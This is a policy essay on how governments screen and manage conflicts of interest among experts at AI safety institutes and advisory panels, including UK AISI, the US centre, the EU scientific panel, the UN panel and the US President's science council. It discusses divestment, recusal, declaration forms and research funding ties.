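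Secondees who work on the highest level of strategy, such as the place of AI in a bid for government funds, need only an up-to-date declaration of interests. At the next level, where the council plans research themes, they can contribute expertise and help with business cases, but they stay out of formal decisions that benefit, or could appear to benefit, themselves, their institutions or their collaborators. When the council designs funding calls and awards grants in a secondee's own field, it keeps the secondee from influencing the work or taking part in decisions, though they may still check that the documents are clearly worded.

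A secondee who wants a grant from the council must tell the chief operating officer, the executive chair's office and the head of the relevant theme as early as possible. The council then handles the application case by case.

This scale is sensible and less burdensome than a total ban, but it is weak at the top. A machine-learning professor who argues that AI deserves a larger share of a national budget benefits the whole field, including the department they will return to, even if no specific grant is at stake. The American exemption for academics on leave has the same gap. It would be hard to close without excluding the people who know the subject, but the council could at least make sure that someone from a competing field takes part in the discussion.

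### Ian Hogarth's terms as chair

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, UK AISI's predecessor, in June 2023. He had invested early in several AI companies, and he agreed terms with the permanent secretary, the top civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's document *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* describes these terms.

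Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his Stability AI shares. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered out of scope.

Hogarth sold the shares at their prices from June 2023, when he took the job, regardless of their value at the time of sale. For example, if a stake was worth £100,000 in June and £300,000 when it was sold (invented figures), he would have received £100,000. He therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in a company's value while he waited for a buyer, even if his taskforce had caused the rise by praising the company's model.

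The financial cost was considerable. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express. An early investor's stake would have grown by less than this 225-fold increase, because later share issues would have reduced its percentage of the company. Hogarth, then still chair, called the choice "expensive" but right.

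He would have fared better under US law, which has no rule freezing the price at the date of appointment. A regular federal employee who must sell assets can also obtain a certificate of divestiture, which defers capital gains tax if the proceeds go into permitted investments such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. Special government employees don't qualify for the certificate.

Hogarth also promised to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information from his role with his outside interests. The second promise matters a great deal because he remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. At Plural, he agreed to stay out of decisions to buy or sell investments in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also gave up any direct economic interest in those companies, except where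 he is only a minority passive investor in a collective fund.

The terms removed the most dangerous incentive, a personal fortune that rose and fell with the companies his staff tested. But he still knew the founders, and he could still profit indirectly through a fund under the passive-investor exception. He also kept directorships at companies including Oriole Networks, which develops optical networking for AI data centres and so benefits when the industry grows faster. His recusal covered procurement, but a chair can also influence which risks an institute studies and how bluntly it reports them.

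The department also judged that his other financial interests and his wife's investments were outside the institute's scope, but it published no full list of them, so outsiders can't check that judgment. UK AISI now does far more cybersecurity work, so a company that was irrelevant in 2023 may be relevant now. The pricing rule is excellent and worth copying, but good terms would also require a published list of interests and a new review whenever the institute takes on a new subject.

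### Who works at the two institutes

UK AISI had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies in May 2026, The Indian Express reported. Transformer wrote in July that this was more than three times the staff of the American centre, which would mean the American centre had about 30. The American centre's annual budget has stayed flat for three years, though this year it also has half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A bill would double the budget to $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that the centre needed closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported.

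UK AISI and its US counterpart offer similar pay. UK AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. A vacancy at the US centre in December 2025 offered between $120,579 and $195,200, according to NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* notes that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers. The gap grows with experience, and some UK AISI staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars.

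Pension and hiring rules make recruiting researchers a little easier for the UK's AI Security Institute. It contributes 28.97% of base salary to pensions, although base salary excludes the "technical talent allowance" that forms part of the advertised pay for technical staff. The institute says it can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas.

Pay may not be the main obstacle to recruiting researchers. The US Department of Homeland Security received more than 14,000 applications for the 50 posts in its AI Corps, many from people at companies such as Meta and Google, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. The corps has since reportedly disbanded, and the department lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months. People will accept less pay for interesting public work, but probably not if they expect their team to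 be disbanded within two years.

Both institutes have lost leaders. In early 2025, the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* listed six leaders: Hogarth, the director Oliver Ilott, the chief technology officer Jade Leung, and three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield. At least four have since left those posts. Gal and Irving have left the institute. Ilott moved to a bigger government job, and in August 2026 took charge of the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

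Also in August, Henry de Zoete became UK AISI's director and Nate Burnikell its chief strategy officer, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported. De Zoete had founded a start-up and advised the government on AI, including on setting up the institute. Burnikell had spent a decade in various ministries. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been on loan from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and returned to a previous position there.

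Leung stepped back from her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute keeps her knowledge, but its vice-chair now also works for Hoover and should include Hoover's donors and research in her declaration of interests.

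Leadership of the American centre has changed faster. The White House removed Collin Burns as director within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over on an interim basis. In November AP reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

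### Skill, the revolving door and the loss to universities

The argument for hiring researchers from companies and universities is that they can test a company's safeguards themselves. Officials without that training would have to rely on the company's own account. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its red team, which attacks models to expose weaknesses, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team's leader, Xander Davies, is a computer scientist who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

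When people move between government and industry through the "revolving door", testers may go easy on a future employer. Short appointments increase this risk. A civil servant with 20 years left in the job has little reason to please a developer, but someone on a two-year contract who earns half the market rate will almost certainly be looking for a new job soon. Section 208 applies only once negotiations have begun, so it doesn't cover a tester who merely hopes for an offer.

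There is no good evidence that this has distorted a test at either institute, and testers could also have an incentive to be strict, since finding embarrassing flaws shows their skill. Still, reducing the risk would be cheap. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can already require departing civil servants to wait before taking a job, or to refrain from lobbying, although these rules are conditions of service, not criminal law. The British institute could require people who led tests of a particular developer to wait six months before joining it, and pay their salary meanwhile. At the £145,000 salary ceiling, that would cost £72,500 a person. An unpaid wait would save the money but put off many of the best applicants.

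Some researchers who leave government go to non-profits instead of companies. Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, left UK AISI to move back to California for family reasons. He has founded a non-profit, Resolution, with several members of the institute's Alignment Team and researchers from the non-profit Timaeus. He says in *Reflections on AISI* that he will continue to advise the institute. He used to think that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI developers, but now calls that "a bad take".

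Resolution wants to raise $100 million to $150 million initially and employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Even $100 million is more than UK AISI's yearly budget. Resolution's founders chose not to join a developer partly so that they could speak out publicly if they find only obstacles. Their choice is good for independent research, but UK AISI still lost its chief scientist and part of a team. Non-profits with rich donors can now also outbid government for researchers.

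Universities are at the bottom of this chain, and they also train new researchers. When a professor leaves, doctoral students lose a supervisor, and reimbursing the professor's salary doesn't replace that supervisor. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post before joining Timaeus. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, so others must train them.

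Judging by the size of these two institutes, government takes far fewer academics than industry does, so it is probably a minor cause of the problem. Secondment does the least harm, provided the professor goes back. An agency could help by paying for a replacement at the university and letting secondees keep a day a week for their students. That day creates a manageable conflict of commitment. Secondees also need permission to publish some of their work.

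### Fellows whom foundations pay

Section 209 bars foundations from topping up a regular federal employee's salary, so they support fellows in other ways. They can fund a university or eligible non-profit that employs the fellow and lends them to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. They can also place fellows in Congress, where the chambers' own ethics rules apply instead of section 208. The host office does not pay for the fellow.

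The best-known dispute began in October 2023, when Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main backer was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Critics said the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that the licensing rules favoured by people worried about catastrophe would protect the largest developers from competition.

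Horizon replied that its fellows hold a range of views, that it doesn't pursue particular policies, and that its funders don't choose or place the fellows. Defenders of such programmes add that congressional offices are small and pay badly, and that without fellows many would get their technical advice from lobbyists, whose employers have a more direct stake in the outcome.

Companies use the same route. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In 2022, it reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid two people in the White House science office. The office's former general counsel had raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

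A foundation affects policy by deciding which expertise to subsidise, which is the critics' main point. If it pays for 12 specialists in catastrophic risk and nobody pays for specialists in benefits fraud or policing, the advice that reaches lawmakers is lopsided even if every fellow is honest and independent. The defenders are right that a fellow is usually better than no expert at all, and a funder that gives no instructions removes the crudest kind of influence, but neither point answers this objection.

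Better rules for individual fellows would solve only part of the problem. The host office should name both the original donor and the intermediary publicly, and keep fellows away from decisions in which that donor has a direct stake. It should choose the subject before looking for a fellow, because otherwise the offer of free staff determines the agenda. Public money is a better way to achieve balance across a whole legislature. A legislature could fund its own fellowships in the fields that donors neglect, for a small sum compared with what it already spends on staff.

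## Selecting experts and screening their interests

An agency can keep a former OpenAI engineer away from tests of OpenAI's models only if it knows the engineer worked there. A government therefore has to ask candidates about their interests before appointing them, then decide what to do about the answers. The EU panel is a useful example because its rules and application form are public and cover nearly every step.

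### From open call to updated declaration

1. **Open call.** The government publishes the task, the criteria and a deadline, so that people whom officials don't already know can apply. The European Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.
2. **Merit test.** Officials check whether the candidate can do the work. The EU wanted a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as cyber offence or measuring the computing power used in training.
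3. **Declaration.** The candidate lists every interest that could bear on the task.
4. **Assessment against the task.** Officials compare the list with the work the expert would actually do. A grant from a chip maker may not matter for a study of deepfakes.
5. **Remedy.** If there is a conflict, officials choose a response to it.
6. **Publication.** The government puts the declaration where outsiders can read it.
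7. **Update.** The expert reports changes, and officials repeat steps 4 to 6.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) came with a declaration of interests form, and another government could copy most of it. Candidates list their jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, research support, expert testimony and seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies from the past five years. They also list patents that the panel's work could affect, and any current investment that exceeds €10,000 in one company or carries at least 5% of its votes. They must report support for their research institution as well as for themselves, so a professor has to mention a company's gift to the laboratory even if none of it paid for their own work.

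Ties to governments and non-profits also count if the organisation has an interest in the panel's field, so an expert may need to declare grants from a ministry as well as from a company.

The question about investments is weaker because it covers only what a candidate owns now. Someone who sold a large stake in a developer a week before applying could omit it there, though they might mention it under the last question, which covers anything else that could seem to undermine their independence.

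Commission officials decide whether an interest declared on the form amounts to a conflict, so a "yes" doesn't by itself disqualify a candidate. The form defines a conflict as an interest that may compromise a person's capacity to act independently, or could reasonably be perceived to do so. The AI Office also checks public information, such as a candidate's publications, rather than relying only on what the candidate declares.

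The Commission publishes members' declarations along with their biographies. It takes steps to keep the declarations out of search results, which protects relatives named in them but makes them harder to find. Each declaration stays public only while the person is a member, and the AI Office keeps the data only until the panel's term ends. A journalist checking in 2030 whether a member owned shares in a company whose model the panel discussed in 2026 may find nothing. Keeping the declarations public for ten years would fix this.

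Members must file a new form when their circumstances change, and the form also covers upcoming activities. But they don't have to confirm each year that nothing has changed, whereas staff of the American testing centre do. An annual confirmation would take a few minutes and catch members who forgot to file a new form.

### When each remedy is enough

| Remedy | What the expert does | When it is enough | What it leaves in place |
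|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Stays off the panel | The interest affects most of the panel's work | Nothing, but the panel loses the expertise |
| Divestment | Sells the holding | The conflict is something the expert can sell | Friendships, loyalties and hopes of a job |
| Recusal | Stays out of particular decisions | The interest affects a few decisions that officials can identify | Informal influence on colleagues |
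| Disclosure | Takes part after declaring the interest | The interest is small, old or remote, and others can check the work | The whole incentive |

Officials choosing between recusal, divestment and exclusion can first estimate how much of the panel's work a candidate's interest affects. Suppose one candidate owns €50,000 of shares in a company that makes a single chatbot, and another owns €50,000 of shares in Nvidia. The first could stay out of decisions about that chatbot. The second has a stake in nearly everything the panel does, because most large developers buy Nvidia's chips and strict rules on any of those developers could reduce sales. Recusal would leave the second candidate with little to do, so that person should sell the shares or stay off the panel.

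Screening should also take account of the expert's influence. Disclosure may be enough for someone who comments on a draft that 59 colleagues will also read, but it isn't enough for the rapporteur, who decides which evidence goes into the draft.

Under the Commission's guidance, officials can respond to a conflict only by rejecting the candidate or by appointing them with restrictions, such as a bar on attending certain meetings, drafting opinions or voting on particular items. The guidance doesn't mention divestment, although the terms that Ian Hogarth accepted at UK AISI's predecessor show that it can work. Candidates can still sell shares before applying, but a good candidate may not think to do so. Officials should tell candidates which holdings cause a problem and give them a few weeks to sell before rejecting them.

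### Two versions of the EU's rule on contracts

The AI Act admits only experts who can show their independence from any provider. It also requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission's 2024 draft of the detailed rules required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all. The final regulation narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

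The call for applicants set a stricter independence requirement than the regulation. Under the regulation, a member may not be a provider's employee or have a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call left out this qualification and barred candidates from having any contract with a provider when they applied or during their term.

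Taken literally, the call would exclude almost everyone, because even paying €20 a month for a chatbot or buying translation software creates a contract with the provider. The Commission presumably didn't apply the rule that way, or it would have struggled to fill 60 seats.

The regulation's wording is more sensible, but officials have to decide what "could affect" someone's independence, and outsiders can't easily check how they decided. Two officials could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a single €5,000 fee for attacking a model to find its weaknesses is too much.

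The two versions could lead to different results for applicants and members. The regulation lets the Commission set selection criteria in the call, so officials could probably reject an applicant over a contract that the regulation would tolerate. The AI Office's power to dismiss a member, however, depends on the regulation. A member who accepts a small contract halfway through the term might therefore stay on, even though the same contract would have ruled them out as an applicant. The Commission could avoid this by listing the contracts that disqualify people, such as paid advice and paid testing, and exempting ordinary purchases on standard terms.

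### How nationality limits the choice

The regulation calls for at least one national of each of the 27 EU member states, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU. As many as 30 of the panel's 60 seats are therefore tied to a particular nationality. None of these countries may have more than three members, and together their nationals must fill at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 seats.

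The minimum of one member per country does not apply if a country has no applicant who meets the criteria, or if applying it would leave the panel short of relevant expertise. On the European Commission's list, every country except Liechtenstein has a member, so 29 seats satisfy the minimum. Seven countries have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. EU and EEA nationals hold 49 seats, and people from elsewhere hold the other 11, one fewer than the rules allow.

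Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, criticised these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission chose the panel. He wrote that member states had pressured the Commission to include them. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a fully prepared expert, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions.

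His concern is reasonable, but the rule is about nationality, not residence, so a Maltese researcher who has spent ten years at a leading laboratory abroad would count for Malta. The quotas may do more harm to the screening of interests. If only two qualified people apply from a small country and one has ties to a developer, officials have a strong reason to accept the other, even if much weaker, or to decide that the ties don't matter.

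### Selection for the UN panel

The UN panel's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations. That is at least 65 applicants for each of the 40 seats, though the total may include unqualified applicants. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people based on expertise, range of disciplines, region and gender, while also considering governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members share a nationality.

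Unlike the EU, the UN allows people who work for AI companies to serve on its panel. The UN's *Panel Members* lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, and a co-founder of the start-up Multiverse Computing. These six make up 15% of the panel. Another member, Leslie Teo, leads Singapore's SEA-LION project.

A looser rule is defensible for a panel that can't demand documents from a company or trigger a decision against one. People who build models also know things that don't appear in published papers. But the UN panel judges how much confidence to place in developers' figures, and an employee of a developer has an interest in that judgement. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their employers can't instruct them as panel members, but those employers still pay their salaries.

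Members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. In describing this duty, the UN doesn't commit to publishing the disclosures or explain what happens after a member makes one. Readers can learn from the biographies that a member works for Meta, but not whether a professor on the panel owns shares in the company. Publishing the disclosures would be an easy improvement, and the panel wouldn't lose any members by doing it.

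### The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

The American government has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of technology executives and investors, to assess the risks of AI. The council advises the president from outside the federal government, and President Trump re-established it in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177. Its purpose includes making recommendations on "strengthening American leadership" in science and technology, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

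The president chooses the members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House announced the first appointments in March 2026 in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). Trump appointed 13 people, and the council can have up to 24 members, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto adviser, and Michael Kratsios co-chair the council.

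Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October and adopted its charter. The task force agreed to commission the council to write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. By 8 November the White House had confirmed that Trump had commissioned the report, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

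All 13 members have a financial stake in AI, according to R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake*. The list below gives their positions in March 2026:

- Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Sergey Brin co-founded Google, both of which develop leading models.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies sell the chips and servers that AI runs on.
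- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz are senior executives at Oracle, which has an infrastructure deal with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years.
- Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI. Fred Ehrsam co-founded a fund that invests in crypto and AI, and David Friedberg runs an investment firm for agricultural technology and biotechnology.
- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy start-ups, which benefit from data centres' demand for electricity.
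- John Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics and the only academic, also co-founded a quantum computing start-up.

Some of these stakes are much more direct than others. Martinis's company could do well or badly whatever the government does about AI safety, whereas a rule that delayed new models could cost Meta or Nvidia a lot of money. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Huang has since resigned from Nvidia, but people who leave a company can keep their shares in it.

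Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that what the council's members lack in scientific credentials, "they make up for in conflicts of interest". Under President Biden, 20 of the council's 30 members belonged to the National Academies, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. Executives, including Su, also served then, but alongside many more scientists.

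Outside advisers whom the president picks for their own judgement normally serve as special government employees. Criminal law then bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances, but only if those are "particular matters", which focus on specific people or a distinct class of people. Advice on a rule for the few companies that train the most advanced models would probably qualify, but a broad report on AI risk may not.

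A federal exemption lets members of advisory committees take part in work on a rule despite a conflict from an outside job, if the rule affects their employer only as part of a class. The exemption doesn't cover conflicts from owning shares, so someone like Mark Zuckerberg, whose fortune is mostly in Meta stock, would have to stay out or get a waiver.

The public may learn little about experts' financial interests, since special government employees usually file their financial reports confidentially. Marc Andreessen also sits on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* that his firm has billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps to shape, but that his disclosure for this role is not public.

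Recusal can't work for a council on which every member has a stake, because nobody would be left to write the report. The White House could instead treat the executives as witnesses and have scientists without large holdings draft the report. It said in March that more appointments would follow, so it could give the remaining seats to such scientists.

### Whether to eliminate conflicts or manage them

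ICCL, the Irish human rights organisation, wanted the EU to avoid conflicts of interest on its scientific panel altogether. Its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL argued that AI providers had invested for years in think tanks and universities to influence enforcers indirectly. It wrote that officials couldn't manage conflicts in such an environment because the influence would be too widespread.

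ICCL expected little difficulty in finding enough panel members without conflicts of interest, since the Commission and member states already fund excellent academics. ICCL suggested that, if the Commission did run short, it put experts with conflicts on the Advisory Forum, a separate body where companies and civil society give their views.

Zenner disagreed, writing that the best people in AI often have ties to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models by attacking them. In his view, this need not be a problem if a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. He also thought an effective panel needed third-party evaluators, who have studied what models can do without being employed by the companies that built them.

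ICCL didn't count the unconflicted academics who could assess a frontier model, and Zenner offered no figures to show that experts with industry ties are better than those without. Both claims are plausible, and each could be true for a different part of the panel's work. There are probably plenty of independent specialists in discrimination law, but far fewer people who know how to test whether a model can escape from a sealed environment.

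A court case that ICCL cited is the best evidence on whether it is enough for an expert group to be impartial as a whole. When the EU's medicines agency reviewed Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence from the French company D&A Pharma, it consulted experts, one of whom was also a principal investigator for a rival product. The Commission refused to authorise Hopveus, and the EU Court of Justice annulled that refusal on 14 March 2024 in case C-291/22 P.

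The company didn't have to prove that the expert had acted unfairly, because the EU's test of objective impartiality requires an authority to offer enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about bias. The expert's second job helped to overturn the Commission's decision even though the expert's group advised a committee of the agency, which in turn advised the Commission.

The AI panel plays a similar role. Its members can alert the AI Office to a risk, and the Commission can then order a provider to change or withdraw a model. A company that received such an order would have good reason to search the members' declarations for a stake in a competitor. The court might treat the panel differently because the AI Office makes its own assessment after an alert, but the Commission would be unwise to rely on that.

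Such lawsuits guard only against bias that hurts the company under review. The company can sue if an expert with ties to a rival helped to restrict its model. But it has no reason to complain if an expert with ties to the company itself helped to block a warning, and people whom the model later harms may never learn that a warning was possible. Governments therefore can't leave conflicts that favour the company to the courts, and need to be at least as strict about them as about conflicts that work against it.

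The judgment weakens Zenner's argument that balance across the whole group is enough. His argument is weaker still for small groups, and the panel gives most of its detailed work to a rapporteur and two contributors. If 12 of the 60 members had ties to a company and officials chose three people at random, they would have about a 49% chance of picking at least one of the 12. Officials don't choose at random and can avoid those members, but they are then managing conflicts task by task, and the balance of the full panel no longer matters much.

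But the judgment doesn't support ICCL's conclusion either. The agency could have removed the conflict by keeping the expert out of that one review, and could still have used the same person to assess a heart medicine. A reasonable rule would exclude people who currently work for providers or hold large stakes in them, and would require people with past jobs or modest grants to recuse themselves where those ties are relevant. Anyone who drafts an opinion about a company should have no tie to it or to its close competitors. The EU's rules are close to this, but they don't forbid large shareholdings outright.

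### Three hard cases

The panel includes several people from organisations that test models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, for example, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI. The following cases are invented and don't describe any member.

A woman directs a non-profit that tests AI models. It earns €2 million a year, including €300,000 (15%) from a contract with one developer. Because the contract is with the non-profit, she is neither employed by the developer nor personally in a contractual relationship with it. Read narrowly, both the regulation and the call would let her in, even though her organisation depends on the developer for income. A self-employed tester with a €3,000 contract could be excluded.

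The declaration form partly corrects this, because she has to list her job and any support the developer gave her organisation. Officials should check what share of the non-profit's income comes from the developer. If it is 15%, she could join the panel but stay out of everything that concerns that developer or its main rivals. If it is 60%, she should not be a member, because losing the contract could close the non-profit. She also has an interest in how the panel recommends testing models, since the recommendation could make her organisation's methods the standard. She can explain those methods to the panel, but someone else should draft the recommendation.

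The next candidate is a law professor at a university whose computer scientists have released a language model. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and other bodies, according to Springlex (2025), a site that reproduces EU legislation, so a university can be one. The Act doesn't count models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release as general-purpose models (Springlex, 2025), so a model that stays in the laboratory wouldn't make the university a provider of a general-purpose model.

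It is less clear whether a university counts as a provider after it releases a model. The Act ties placing a model on the market to commercial activity, whether the model is paid or free, and lawyers could disagree about whether a free download from a university qualifies. If the university is a provider, the call would exclude the law professor as its employee, along with every historian and botanist there. As more universities release models, that reading would shrink the pool of eligible academics for no good reason.

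The regulation may be more lenient if "which could affect their independence" applies to employment as well as contracts, but the wording is ambiguous. It would be sensible for the law professor to declare the model and take part in everything except decisions about it. A colleague who led the model's development has a much stronger interest and should also stay out of decisions on rules that could burden competing models.

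The last candidate has no ties to industry himself, but his wife owns €40,000 of Alphabet shares. Although the rule on jobs and contracts doesn't cover her, the form covers interests of a spouse, children or parents that could seem to undermine the candidate's independence, whatever their value. He must also tell her that the Commission will publish the information.

If a warning about a Google model reduced Alphabet's share price by 2%, the expert and his wife would lose €800 on her shares. That gives him a modest incentive to avoid such a warning, but officials can easily remove it by keeping him out of decisions about Google. The Commission can't order his wife to sell, though the couple may prefer that. American law would treat her shares as his own, and they exceed its $15,000 exemption.

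He shouldn't join the panel, however, if his spouse is an early employee of a private AI developer and most of the family's wealth is in its shares, because almost any strict rule on general-purpose models could affect that wealth. The definition of "spouse" includes registered partners but not other live-in partners, whose shares create the same incentive. Candidates should report those shares under the form's last question.

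### What recusal costs

Recusals make it harder for the EU panel to issue a qualified alert, because the regulation requires a simple majority "of the members". On a full panel of 60, that means 31 votes. If 12 members step aside because of ties to the company, the panel still needs 31 votes from the remaining 48, or almost 65% of them.

| Members who step aside | Members who can vote | Share of them who must agree |
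|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52% |
| 6 | 54 | 57% |
| 12 | 48 | 65% |
| 20 | 40 | 78% |
| 29 | 31 | 100% |

A recusal therefore has the same effect as a vote against the alert. If 29 of the 48 remaining members think a model is dangerous, the alert fails by two votes, even though they make up about 60% of those remaining. Recusal also makes it harder to request documents from a company, because a request needs the support of 20 members. That is a third of the full panel, but 42% of a panel of 48.

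This can perversely protect companies that fund a lot of research. If grants from one developer reached 30 of the 60 members and all of them stepped aside, the panel couldn't issue an alert about that developer's models even if the other 30 agreed. This could happen without the developer intending it, since a large developer may fund that many laboratories for ordinary reasons.

The panel's rules of procedure can't fully solve the problem. The regulation requires the panel to publish these rules, including on voting, and lets it add more specific procedures for alerts. But the rules can't lower a minimum set by the regulation, which has no exception for members who recuse themselves. The reserve list of qualified applicants doesn't help, because the Commission can use it to replace members who leave the panel but not those who sit out one vote.

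The silence procedure, which the rules must include, could cause the opposite problem, because the silence of someone who has stepped aside could count as consent. The rules should state that this silence counts as neither consent nor objection.

The Commission could fix the main problem by amending the regulation so that an alert needs a majority of only the members who are free to vote. With 12 recusals, an alert would need 25 votes. A fixed minimum of 20 votes would prevent a few members from issuing an alert after mass recusals, and would match the support the panel already needs to request documents. Until then, officials should limit recusals to real conflicts. A member who once gave a paid talk at a company can declare it and vote. A member whose laboratory depends on that company's money should still be recused, even though the recusal makes an alert harder to pass.

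## Research funding and experts with several posts

The EU excludes from its scientific panel employees of AI companies and people whose contracts with those companies could affect their independence. But companies also support research without employing the researchers, so an expert who works for no AI company can still run a laboratory that would shrink by half without one's help.

### Ties that an employment test misses

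A company grant usually goes to a university, which spends it on equipment and staff for one professor's laboratory. The grant doesn't change the professor's salary, but losing it may mean laying off researchers, so the professor has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company. Unrestricted gifts can create just as much dependence as contracts. They let the professor choose the research, but a company can end a yearly gift without giving a reason.

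Computing credits are vouchers for using a company's computers or AI models. They are easy to leave out of a list of grants because no money changes hands. They can also tie a laboratory to one supplier, because switching may mean rewriting code and repeating tests. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project's support included computing resources from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. DIGIT reported that the cloud credits were worth up to £5 million.

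With a student fellowship, a company pays a doctoral student's fees and living costs, and sometimes offers an internship. The supervisor receives nothing personally and might truthfully declare no company funding, even if fellowships pay for much of the laboratory's work. A supervisor may also hesitate to criticise a company where their students hope to find jobs.

Joint appointments are more visible, but an employment test misses them if it covers only a person's main job. Matt Clifford was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, when he decided to take a post at Anthropic. Officials learned of his plan on 31 July 2026 and agreed safeguards with him in August, according to the science minister's letter to a parliamentary committee (McDonald, 2026). Under the safeguards, Clifford would stay out of decisions that could be considered to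 benefit Anthropic, and nobody could use information from his ARIA role to Anthropic's advantage.

He announced the job on 2 September and decided four days later to resign from ARIA, saying he did not want it to distract from the agency's work. He agreed to stay until 6 November. For those two months the department barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic and told it to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. The ban did not affect existing partnerships, such as the Alignment Project, whose 16 backers listed by the AI Security Institute include both ARIA and Anthropic.

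Foundation grants can indirectly tie recipients to an AI company if the foundation's donors made their wealth from AI. The 2026 newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI, including on its rating method.

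Anthropic has consistently ranked first in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI has lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which doesn't look like favouritism. The article found no published conflict-of-interest policy at SaferAI. A rule about jobs and contracts would miss the tie to Anthropic, because it can exist without anyone at SaferAI having a contract with the company.

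### How common these ties are

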